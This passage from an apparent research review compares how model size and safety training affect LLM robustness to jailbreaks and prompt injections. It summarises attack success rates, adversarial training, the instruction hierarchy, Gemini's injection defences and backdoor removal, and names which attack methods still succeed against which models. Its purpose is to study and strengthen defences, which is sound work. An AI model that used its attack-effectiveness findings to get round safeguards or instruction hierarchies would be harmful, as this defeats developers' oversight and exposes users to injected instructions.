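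Attack success depended on how capable the attacker was relative to the target. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and defined the gap as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The median trend across most of the targets was

logit(p) = 1.73δ − 0.79

Their strongest attacker scored about 0.62. According to this formula, the attacker would succeed on 68% of requests against a target that scored 0.40, 31% against an equally capable target, and 9% against one that scored 0.80.

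So a new small model may also resist jailbreaks better than an old large one simply because it is more capable. The four-cell formula would count that advantage as a gain from newer training, even if the developer had not changed its safety training.

All three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B were much more robust than their MMLU-Pro scores predicted, but later Llama models were not. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.41 and the older Llama 2 70B scored 0.33, so going by the scores, the newer, smaller model should have been harder to break. Panfilov and colleagues point out that Llama 2 was known for over-refusal and that Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training. Safety training can therefore matter more than capability, and a developer can lose its benefits in the next release.

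The results conflict less with those of Wang and colleagues than they first appear to. Attack success fell only gradually as targets approached the strongest attacker's capability, then quickly once they surpassed it. Models with fewer than 5 billion parameters are far below that point. Even Llama 3.1 70B, one of the larger models that Sachdeva and colleagues found easier to attack, scored 0.59. Greater capability may mainly help weak models understand a jailbreak, while the strongest models can also recognize it as one.

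The targets that were more capable than every attacker were all commercial models, which differ from the open-weight ones in training and possibly in filters. These differences could account for some of the sharp drop. However, the trend for Qwen2.5 alone predicted the commercial models' results well, which is some evidence that the capability gap itself matters.

### Two generations of Qwen

Wang and colleagues tested small and larger models from both Qwen2.5 and its successor, Qwen3, which is enough for a four-cell comparison. The sizes don't match exactly, but they are close:

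| Attack success rate | Plain harmful requests | Average of all 12 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B (old, small) | 12.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B (old, large) | 14.3% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (new, small) | 35.7% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 4B (new, large) | 22.9% | 40.5% |

The new small model did worse than the old large one in both columns. For plain requests, b is about +1.3 and c about +0.1, so the new generation was much worse and size hardly mattered in the old one. Qwen3 0.6B gave harmful answers to 25 of the 70 questions, and Qwen2.5 0.5B to 9. For the average, b is only about +0.2, and plain requests account for two-fifths of the rise.

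Wu and colleagues' results allow the same comparison for bigger models and a later generation, Qwen3.5. They used an automated attack in two ways, either tailoring it to each model with access to its weights or developing it on Qwen2.5 14B and reusing it on the others:

| Attack success rate | Tailored to each model | Developed on Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (old, small) | 50.6% | 41.9% |
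| Qwen2.5 32B (old, large) | 20.1% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B (new, small) | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B (new, large) | 37.9% | 52.3% |

The new small model again did worse than the old large one, with the attacker's odds about seven times higher under tailored attacks. The effect of size depended on the attack, since c is −1.40 for tailored attacks but +0.59 for reused ones. The coefficient b is positive for both, at +0.53 and +0.76. Reusing attacks from a Qwen2.5 model would normally put the older generation at a disadvantage, so the reuse is unlikely to explain why the small Qwen3.5 model did worse.

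A comparison of four cells can also miss a peak at intermediate sizes. Wu and colleagues tested several other sizes and found that their stronger tailored attack worked best on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the 9-billion Qwen3.5 and the 12-billion Gemma 3, and less well on both smaller and larger models. Their figures need some caution because the paper also lists a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a size Google never released.

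On a different test, the jailbreak leaderboard in *aiXamine* (2026), the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 98.8 out of 100, and three larger versions scored between 98.7 and 99.5. One of the three attack methods adapted to the target's answers, but none used its weights. All four scores are too close to 100 to show whether size makes a difference.

Tests can also be too hard to show an effect of model size. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) studied prefill attacks, which are easy for anyone running a model on their own computer. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones from the same family, but the attacks eventually succeeded almost every time against nearly all the models tested.

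### Newer releases of Llama, Gemma and Qwen

Llama's newer small model also did worse than its older, larger ones. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 30.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 18.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 17.2% for Llama 3 8B. The newer release brought no clear gain at 8B, so the 3B model's smaller size could plausibly explain its weakness, although Meta may also have trained it differently.

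Google's Gemma models did not improve steadily either. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated attacker on one model from each of four generations:

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 9 billion | 12 billion | 31 billion |
| Attack success rate | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |

Each model is both newer and larger than the one before, so these results can't separate the two effects. Despite being newer and larger, Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 in all three of Mitra's runs. He suspects that adding image processing disrupted its safety training. Gemma 4 can also process images and did best overall, but its improvement was uneven. The success rate of cybercrime attacks fell from 83% for Gemma 3 to 2% for Gemma 4, while misinformation attacks still succeeded 53% of the time.

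Wang and colleagues' results include Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters each. The average attack success rate rose from 32.3% for the first Gemma to 34.9% for version 1.1 and 38.4% for Gemma 2. These changes are small, but they don't suggest that newer training made the models more robust.

The clearest improvement at a fixed size comes from a test of coding agents. In *V³AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks in which they could cause harm, such as by leaking passwords. Some of the dangerous instructions came from the user and others from files or web pages. Qwen3.8 27B avoided harm in 310 cases where Qwen3.5 27B had caused it, and the reverse happened in only five. The two models have the same parameter count, so size can't explain the difference. The choice of tasks may have exaggerated it, however, because Feng and colleagues adjusted them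 using a small Qwen3.5 model and aimed for tasks on which that model caused harm.

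## Experiments that change the size and keep the training

Two models in one family can differ in safety training as well as in size, and outsiders usually can't tell how much the training differs. The cleanest way to isolate size is to train several models the same way, varying only the number of parameters, and then attack them all. Researchers have mostly done this with small models, because they have to pay for the training again at each size.

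### Human attackers in 2022

Anthropic made an early attempt. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, compared models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, each in four versions:

- a plain language model, with one example conversation to show it how to act as an assistant
- a prompted model, with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
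- a rejection-sampling model, which wrote 16 answers and showed only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful
- a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose training rewarded answers that the scoring model rated highly

The attackers were 324 crowdworkers, who made almost 39,000 attempts without knowing which model they were attacking. In each conversation, they tried to get the model to produce something harmful, then rated their success from 0 to 4. The scoring model also rated each conversation by its most harmful response.

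By the scoring model's ratings, only the RLHF version became harder to attack as it grew, and the other three showed no trend. Rejection sampling gave the best protection overall, although RLHF matched it at 52 billion parameters. The answers produced with rejection sampling tended to be harmless because they were evasive.

The attackers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. That weakens the RLHF result, because RLHF trains a model to earn high ratings from a scoring model, and the larger models may just have become better at that. The scoring model used in training also grew with the model it trained, so size was not quite the only change. The human ratings were also noisy, though, and when other people reviewed a sample of the conversations, they often disagreed about whether an attack had worked.

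### Classifiers without safety training

Three sizes are too few to establish a trend. Howe and colleagues used ten sizes of Pythia, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They turned the models into classifiers by replacing the output layer with one that chooses between two labels, leaving the Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on up to six tasks: sorting spam, judging film reviews, choosing the more helpful of two AI conversations, choosing the more harmless one, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words.

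Classifiers are useful here because it is obvious whether an attack has worked, and even a tiny model can do most of the tasks. On spam detection, the smallest Pythia model was right 98% of the time before any attack and the largest 99%, so a difference in robustness can't come from one model being much better at the task.

All three attacks added text to the input. One used random text, while the other two searched for text that would push the model towards the wrong label. Larger Pythia models were often, but not always, harder to attack. Size made no difference on the word length task, and the film review and spam results showed opposite effects, as described earlier. In Qwen2.5, greater size helped on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

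Newer models show the same inconsistency. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three reward models (models that score the quality of answers) with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. All three were trained on the same 26 million comparisons, apparently without adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, but an attack that inserted sentences worked better on larger models.

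For their seventh task, Howe and colleagues instead sent harmful requests to the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had already had safety training. Robustness rose steadily with size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which they attribute to larger models benefiting more from safety training. They couldn't test this explanation on the chat models, whose training is not fully public, but they could test it on classifiers they safety-trained themselves.

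### Adversarial training at different sizes

In each round of training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples using the current version of the model and added the results to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some ordinary. Each round used a slightly stronger attack than the last.

This worked quickly at every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But they needed more computation overall, because training a larger model on each example takes more computation and the saving in examples didn't make up for it.

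Canale (2026) quantified this in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* by reanalysing the published spam results for the eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10% without a significant loss of accuracy. For a model with N parameters, the number of training examples needed to reach the target scaled as N^−0.42, and the compute needed scaled as N^0.60.

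Suppose a small model needs 1,000 examples, and training it on one example costs one unit of compute. A model ten times as large then needs 10^−0.42, or 38%, as many examples, at about ten units each:

| | Small model | Model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | 1,000 | 380 |
| Compute per example | 1 | 10 |
| Compute needed | 1,000 | 3,800 |

The large model needs 3.8 times as much compute, close to the factor of 4.0 that the other exponent gives. Which model ends up more robust depends on how the developer divides the safety budget:

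- If both models get the same 380 examples, the large one reaches the target and the small one falls well short.
- If both get 1,000 units of compute, the small one reaches the target, while the large one sees only 100 of the 380 examples it needs.
- If both get safety training in proportion to their pretraining compute, the large one has far more than it needs. For Pythia, the share of pretraining compute needed to reach the target fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

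A developer that gives every tier the same safety data should therefore find that its large models are more robust. One that uses the same compute on every tier may find that its small models are more robust, although the large models could still lead if they started out more robust. Howe and colleagues found that large models that started out more robust stayed ahead during adversarial training but didn't widen the gap.

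By the same arithmetic, a model a tenth of the size needs about 2.6 times as many examples to reach the same robustness, or between 2.0 and 3.3 times given the uncertainty in the exponent. A developer could plausibly increase its adversarial data that much from one generation to the next, which suggests how a new small model can catch up with an old large one. The figure comes from spam classifiers facing one kind of attack, so it gives only a rough idea of what a chat model would need.

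The experiment also has a flaw. To keep total compute similar, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and the attacks used in training grew stronger more slowly for the small models. Canale thinks this probably made the small models appear to need more compute than they did. With a uniform schedule, the large models' disadvantage in compute might be bigger. The four smallest models did share a schedule, but their results are too uncertain to show whether it would be.

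Size also couldn't make up for training on a different attack. After adversarial training with random text, no model reached the 10% target against the stronger attack that uses the model's weights. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task.

### Attacks that the training did not cover

Developers can't train on every attack in advance, so it matters how well the protection carries over to new ones. Howe and colleagues found that size sometimes helped with this, depending on how the new attack differed from the one used in training:

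| Change from the training attack | Result |
|---|---|
| A weaker search method | Protection carried over about equally well at every size |
| From random text to a much stronger search | Small models gained more than large ones, but stayed very vulnerable |
| Attack text near the end of the input instead of at the very end | Large models kept most of their protection, and small ones gained it slowly or stopped improving |
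| Attack text at the start of the input | Protection did not carry over reliably at any size |

In the second row, adversarial training cut the attack success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learned a simple rule for spotting odd text, which improved their poor score but didn't help large models that were already doing better.

The third row is the most relevant to commercial models, because it may explain why GPT-5.6 Luna resisted OpenAI's automated attacker so well but did badly on the Gray Swan benchmark. The pattern in the classifiers didn't hold for every task, though. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model handled the moved text when classifying spam, but not on the harder task of judging harmlessness.

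### Spending on attack and defence

Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. At every model size, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling the compute used to search for an attack.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this relationship is a line with a slope below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, a developer would have to spend four times as much to double the attacker's costs. The slope was even worse for the defender when the attacker used a method that the training hadn't covered.

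For the same amount of compute used on defence, larger models took more compute to attack. If this trend continued at larger sizes, attacking a model would eventually take more compute than defending it. But part of this advantage exists only because larger models take more compute to run, and these attacks run the model many times. Before adversarial training, larger Pythia models also took more attack steps to break, whereas Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Someone attacking a chatbot with a ready-made jailbreak needs few steps, so a larger model adds little to the compute they need.

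### From classifiers to chat models

The classifier results show that size and training can interact in this way, but the numbers probably don't apply to commercial chat models. A classifier chooses between two answers on one narrow task, while a chat model has to work out what a user wants. Attacks on chat models are also often persuasive writing rather than strings of odd text. Correlations across open-weight models suggest that greater capability can help a chat model recognize a jailbreak or help it follow one. The classifier experiments largely remove that influence.

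*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on chat models. The researchers gave the same safety training to models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same text. They had three separate pretraining runs at each size and trained four versions of each, which made 12 models per size. They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They were testing whether repeating the training would leave a model open to the same jailbreaks, not which size was the most robust.

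Versions built on the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. Between separate runs, the correlation fell to 0.78 at 150 million parameters, 0.77 at 300 million and 0.81 at 1 billion. Which jailbreaks worked therefore depended partly on chance at every size.

Chance matters more than most comparisons allow for. When Chang and colleagues repeated the pretraining of 1-billion-parameter models with the same data and a new random seed, the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the most effective in only 27% of pairs of models. When they repeated only the safety training, the figure was 67%. A single model's average rate of failing to refuse typically differed by 3.4 percentage points from the average across models trained on the same data. Companies release one model per tier, so a gap of a few points between two released models could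 be due to chance.

Tests of larger chat models do compare success rates by size, but with less control over the training. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, treating the safety training as constant because the models belong to one family. These are the success rates within ten attempts:

| | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
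| Search using the model's weights | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| Prompts rewritten by another language model | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Larger models resisted the first attack, which takes the most compute, noticeably better than smaller ones, but they resisted the other two only slightly better. The first attack needed 20 times as much compute to succeed half of the time against the largest model as against the smallest. Most of that increase comes from the compute used in each step, since the largest model has about 14 times as many parameters and takes roughly 14 times as much compute to run.

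Allowing ten attempts may hide an effect of size on the cheap attacks. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, gave Qwen2.5 models one attempt at each of 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreaks:

| | Plain request | Inside a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% |

If each attempt succeeds 51.2% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is more than 99%. The 7-billion-parameter model would then look almost as weak as the smallest one.

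The largest model did much better than the smallest, but a good part of its lead also appeared without jailbreaks. Its odds of giving harmful help were about 7 times lower for plain requests and 17 times lower for jailbreaks. Across all 12 models that Pal tested, jailbreaks multiplied the odds of harmful help by 6 to 18. This factor differed slightly between large and small models, but the difference nearly vanished after correction for the judge's mistakes. Larger models seem to have been more willing to refuse in general, rather than especially good at recognizing jailbreaks.

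Pal's small and large models differed in more than size. The small models ran locally in compressed form, the large ones ran through online services, and the two groups used different settings for generating text. The judge's agreement with a human checker was also lowest for the models that were jailbroken most often. Subtracting every incoherent answer still left a wide gap between small and large models, so the judge's mistakes alone are unlikely to explain it, but compression might account for some of it.

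Canale ran a further experiment with the same corrective training on seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It tested whether larger models need fewer examples to correct faults other than vulnerability to jailbreaks. For risky stated preferences, such as a wish for power, a tenfold increase in size cut the number of examples needed to about 30% of what it had been. For false answers it cut the number to about 9%, but the larger models also gave fewer false answers to begin with. When the target was to halve each model's own starting rate, the number fell to about 37%.

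Removing a planted backdoor (a hidden bad response to a secret trigger) took between 128 and 256 examples at every model size when the training included the trigger. Without the trigger, up to 4,096 examples of safety training removed the backdoor at only one of the five sizes tested. Sample efficiency therefore seems to extend beyond classifiers, but not to every fault, and it helps little if the training doesn't cover the problem.

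To apply these findings to a commercial model family, we would need to know how the company divides its safety training between tiers, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses enough detail. OpenAI says its GPT-6 models had the same types of data and training, and the flagship, Astra, resisted jailbreaks better than Luna in every category. This is consistent with every tier getting the same safety data, but also with OpenAI spending more on its flagship.

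## Experiments that change the training and keep the model

Testing the effect of training takes fewer resources than testing the effect of size, which requires a separate model for each size. Researchers can attack one finished model, train it a little more, and attack it again. Its parameter count and pretraining data stay the same. In the four-cell formula, this measures b without any contribution from c and narrows b down to one of the many changes between generations.

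### How the instruction hierarchy works

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) described the method that OpenAI used in GPT-4o mini three months later. They argued that jailbreaks and prompt injections both work because models give a stranger's text the same authority as the developer's instructions. Their hierarchy puts the developer's system message first, the user's messages second, and text from tools, such as web pages, last.

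A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. If a developer has set up a car sales assistant, it should follow a user's request to speak Spanish but not a request to sell a car for a dollar. The model should ignore a conflicting instruction, or refuse if ignoring it leaves nothing to do.

Wallace and colleagues made the training examples mostly with other language models. For compatible instructions, a model wrote a request with several parts, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and split it up. The system message might ask for a poem, and the user for Spanish and 20 lines. The correct answer was the one the model would have given to the whole request.

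To create examples of conflicting instructions, a model wrote system messages with rules, such as never giving legal advice, and then user messages that tried to get around them. The correct answer in these cases is usually what the model would have written if it had never seen the user's instruction.

Tasks such as translation needed a different approach, because any instruction in the text is more text to translate. Wallace and colleagues ran a model with an extra message telling it not to follow such instructions, and used GPT-4 to discard the cases where the model followed them anyway. They then trained on the remaining answers with the extra message removed, so the model learned to behave as if the message were still there.

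For web browsing, they treated every instruction on a page as a conflict. They trained an attacker model to write injections that confused the original model. The correct answer was the one for the same page without the injection.

### Results on GPT-3.5 Turbo

Wallace and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo further training on ordinary tasks, but only one copy also received the hierarchy examples. The other copy serves as a control, so extra training in general can't explain a difference between the two.

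Training on the hierarchy examples improved resistance on all the main tests, by as much as 63% for attempts to extract the system message. Wallace and colleagues deliberately left some attacks out of the training, including jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and injections through tools other than the browser. Resistance to these attacks also improved, by up to 34%, and by over 30% for jailbreaks. Describing the hierarchy in the system message worked much less well than training on it.

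Wallace and colleagues conclude that the model had internalized the hierarchy, but their jailbreak tests put the attack in the system message, which has the highest rank. Ranking the instructions correctly would not have helped the model there, so the jailbreak result is odd evidence for their conclusion. The model may instead have learned to distrust text that looks like an attack.

The over-refusal results fit this explanation. The trained copy did nearly as well as the control on most harmless requests, but worse on two sets designed to look suspicious. One contained harmless requests with jailbreak wording, and the other contained innocent questions about the system message. Some of the gain against jailbreaks may therefore have come from greater caution.

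### GPT-5 mini before and after training

OpenAI repeated the idea on a much newer small model. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 mini further to produce GPT-5 Mini-R, which they describe in *IH-Challenge*. By then OpenAI had split the top rank into system and developer, which ranked above user and tool, in that order.

They define correct behaviour with sets. Let B₀ be all possible responses and Cᵢ the responses that satisfy the instructions of rank i, counting down from the top. Then

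Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message requires the word "kiwi", the user asks for Spanish, and a web page contains an instruction to leave "kiwi" out. The model should reply in Spanish, include "kiwi", and ignore the web page's instruction because it conflicts with the system message.

OpenAI lists three ways training on such conflicts can go wrong. A model may fail because the task is too hard rather than because it misjudged the ranks. A language model used as a judge may reward the wrong answers. And the model being trained may learn to refuse everything because that earns a high score.

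To avoid the first two problems, Guo and colleagues used simple tasks that a short Python program could grade. One group of tasks had a single rule, such as not revealing a PIN, and a second group combined two to six rules. A third group asked for a particular piece of information from a message, in a strict format. The fourth group tested for over-refusal with harmless requests that looked forbidden, where a refusal counted as failure.

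During training, a separate model without safety guardrails wrote the lower-ranked message. It tested an attack on the current version of GPT-5 mini and used the result to revise the attack, repeating this until it stopped or ran out of attempts. GPT-5 mini then answered the final version several times, and reinforcement learning favoured the answers that passed the Python check. The attacks got harder as GPT-5 mini improved.

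Here are the scores on tests that differ from the training tasks, where higher is better:

| | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Maths tutor, rule in system message | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Maths tutor, rule in developer message | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| System–user conflicts | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| System–developer conflicts | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Developer–user conflicts | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Gandalf password game, system message | 0.99 | 0.99 |
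| Gandalf password game, developer message | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| TensorTrust attack game, system message | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| TensorTrust attack game, developer message | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| RealGuardrails, distractors | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| System IFEval | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| OpenAI's prompt injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The largest gain was on OpenAI's own injection test, which uses a fixed set of attacks. The gain on CyberSecEval 2, an outside benchmark that includes injections, was only 0.03. Several of the other tests left little room for improvement.

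Human attackers who could adapt provide a better test. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the models on the same types of task as in training, with a bonus for success. The attackers broke GPT-5 mini on 36.2% of tasks and GPT-5 Mini-R on 11.7%, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against Mini-R and 33 against GPT-5 mini. That is a change of −1.45 on the logit scale, which cut the attackers' odds of success to about a quarter. The gain from one round of extra training was similar to the b of −1.78 between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's computer-use test, although the tests are very different.

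Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks for harmful content out of the training tasks because a simple program can't reliably grade them. But they tested the model on difficult safety-related conversations, with a safety policy in the system message, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. This shows that training on trivial rules can carry over to serious ones, but only when the serious rules are written into the prompt. The test doesn't measure how well the model resists a determined jailbreaker.

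### What the extra training cost

GPT-5 Mini-R kept its scores on science questions (0.83) and competition maths (0.94, up from 0.93). It became slightly worse at ordinary chat. Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its over-refusal score improved from 0.79 to 1.00 on tasks like those in training and barely changed on TensorTrust, from 0.91 to 0.90.

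Guo and colleagues also trained a version without the tasks that penalize over-refusal:

| | All four groups of tasks | Without the over-refusal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.941 | 0.957 |
| Avoiding over-refusal | 0.950 | 0.831 |
| Safety | 0.957 | 0.974 |
| Helpfulness on safety-related requests | 0.773 | 0.613 |

The second version looks better on robustness and safety alone, but it gained less than two points on each and lost 16 points on helpfulness. A developer could make a new small model appear to improve just by leaving out a few training examples.

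### What the GPT-5 mini experiment isolates

Size and pretraining can't explain the difference in robustness between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 Mini-R, because both are the same for the two models. This comparison is therefore the clearest evidence that a change in training alone can make a commercial small model much more robust.

Guo and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which part of the training produced the gain. The model was trained to rank instructions, but it was also trained against attacks tailored to its weaknesses and received more reinforcement learning overall, including some on ordinary tasks. Wallace and colleagues had a control copy that received extra training without hierarchy examples. Guo and colleagues report no such control, so some of the gain could come from the additional reinforcement learning.

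The experiment also measures the effect of adding to OpenAI's usual safety training, which GPT-5 mini had already received. Guo and colleagues didn't give a larger GPT-5 model the same added training, so we can't tell whether it would have gained more or less.

When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker against the finished GPT-5 Mini-R, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed throughout training.

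### Google's adversarial training of Gemini

Google used a similar approach for Gemini 2.5, but only against prompt injection. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe three steps:

1. They created many realistic conversations in which the model used tools and had access to private information.
2. They used automated attackers to find injections that made the model leak this information, and inserted thousands of them into the conversations.
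3. They ran the model again with a warning not to expose private data, and kept the answers that ignored the injection and completed the user's task.

Google then trained the model on these answers, with additional reinforcement learning. The training included attacks that misused an email tool but none that misused a calendar tool, so the calendar attacks tested whether the protection carried over. The next table gives the success rates of three automated attack methods that each adapted to the model under attack. Beam Search looks for odd strings of text, while the other two use ordinary language.

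| | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |

Attack success fell by 47 percentage points on average, but the drop varied widely. Attacks using odd strings almost stopped working, while TAP still succeeded almost every time in the calendar scenario.

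Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. They note that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested it only with these old attacks. Many comparisons between an old large model and a new small one rely on fixed attacks like these.

This experiment changed the model as well as the training, unlike the GPT-5 mini experiment. Gemini 2.5 was much more capable than Gemini 2.0, and Shi and colleagues think this made the ordinary-language attacks harder to defend against, because a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better. If they are right, the training achieved more than the table shows.

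Google's earlier releases help separate the two changes. Shi and colleagues had been running their attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. Capabilities improved dramatically, but robustness to injections did not, and newer versions were occasionally easier to attack. Robustness improved once Google trained for it. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that a model doesn't become robust just by being newer.

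A written warning in the prompt was sometimes a more effective defence than adversarial training. In the calendar scenario, the warning cut TAP's success rate against the older Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, compared with 94.6% against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 without the warning. Gemini 2.5 with the warning did best, at 6.2%. A newer model can therefore look much worse than an older one if only the older one has a good prompt.

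### Training models to reason about safety rules

Ranking instructions doesn't help much when a user asks for something harmful and nobody has written a rule against it in the prompt. For this, OpenAI trains its reasoning models to remember the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model the relevant safety rules along with a request, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
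3. It removes the rules from the prompt and trains the model on the reasoning and the answer, so that the model learns to recall the rules itself.
4. It uses reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with a second model that can see the rules as the judge.

Older methods used the rules only to decide which answers were good, and the model had to infer the rules from examples. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks for help evading the police and encodes the request to disguise it. The model decodes the message, detects the trick, recalls the rule and refuses.

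OpenAI found that o1, which had this training, did better than GPT-4o both at refusing jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests. But the two models differed in much more than safety training. Experiments on open-weight models come closer to isolating its effect.

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) applied the same kind of safety training to two sizes of Qwen3. On its safety score, lower is better:

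| | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 41.7 | 38.2 |
| After | 11.5 | 8.0 |

In this four-cell comparison, the two generations are the same models before and after one change in training. If the scores are treated as attack success rates, the effect of training (b) is −1.71 and the effect of size (c) is −0.15. The trained small model's odds of an unsafe response were almost five times lower than the untrained large model's, and nearly all of that difference came from training. The sizes differ by less than a factor of two. If the effect of size continued at the same rate, a tenfold increase would have an effect of about −0.60, a third of the effect of training. Both models kept almost all of their reasoning ability.

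Making a small model safer may not take much data. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) examined models that had become less safe after learning to reason about harmless subjects. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning gave a 7-billion-parameter model a low attack success rate without reducing its reasoning ability, though the model also became less compliant in general. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), similar training improved the safety of models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. These results make it plausible that a developer could, with little effort, make a small model much safer or much less safe between releases.

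### More time to reason

Researchers can also keep a model's size and training fixed and change only how long it reasons. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) does this with OpenAI's o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, without any adversarial training for the tasks.

More reasoning helped most when the correct behaviour was unambiguous. In one test, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked section of text in which an attacker tried to change the answer. At any given attack strength, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same usually happened when attackers planted instructions in web pages.

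Longer reasoning improved resistance to a fixed set of known jailbreaks for harmful requests. But an automated attacker that kept rewording its requests succeeded within a few attempts, however long the models reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues think this is partly because the reworded requests no longer clearly broke OpenAI's rules, so answering them wasn't always a mistake.

They also had 40 people attack o1-preview without knowing how long it was reasoning. Attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning settings and 22.6 at the highest. The three settings in between hardly differed. Doubling the attacker's effort is useful, but it is a small effect compared with those of the safety training described above.

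The larger o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini mostly behaved alike on the arithmetic tests, but o1-preview was much better at resisting an attack designed to make a model cut its reasoning short. If that holds generally, a small model that relies on reasoning for robustness has a weakness that a larger one may not share.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They forced each model to stop reasoning at a set limit, or to continue until it reached that limit. When they raised the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that the 32-billion-parameter QwQ ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. The prompts had told the models not to follow such instructions, so longer reasoning gave them more chance to apply a rule they already had.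 Longer reasoning made no clear difference on harmful requests.

Longer reasoning can even be a weakness if attackers can read it, because each extra token is another chance to reveal a secret. If the chance is one in 10,000 per token, a leak is 1% likely within 100 tokens and 80% likely within 16,000. Wu and colleagues found that resistance fell steeply as reasoning grew longer. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of the injected instruction fell from about 90% to below 20%.

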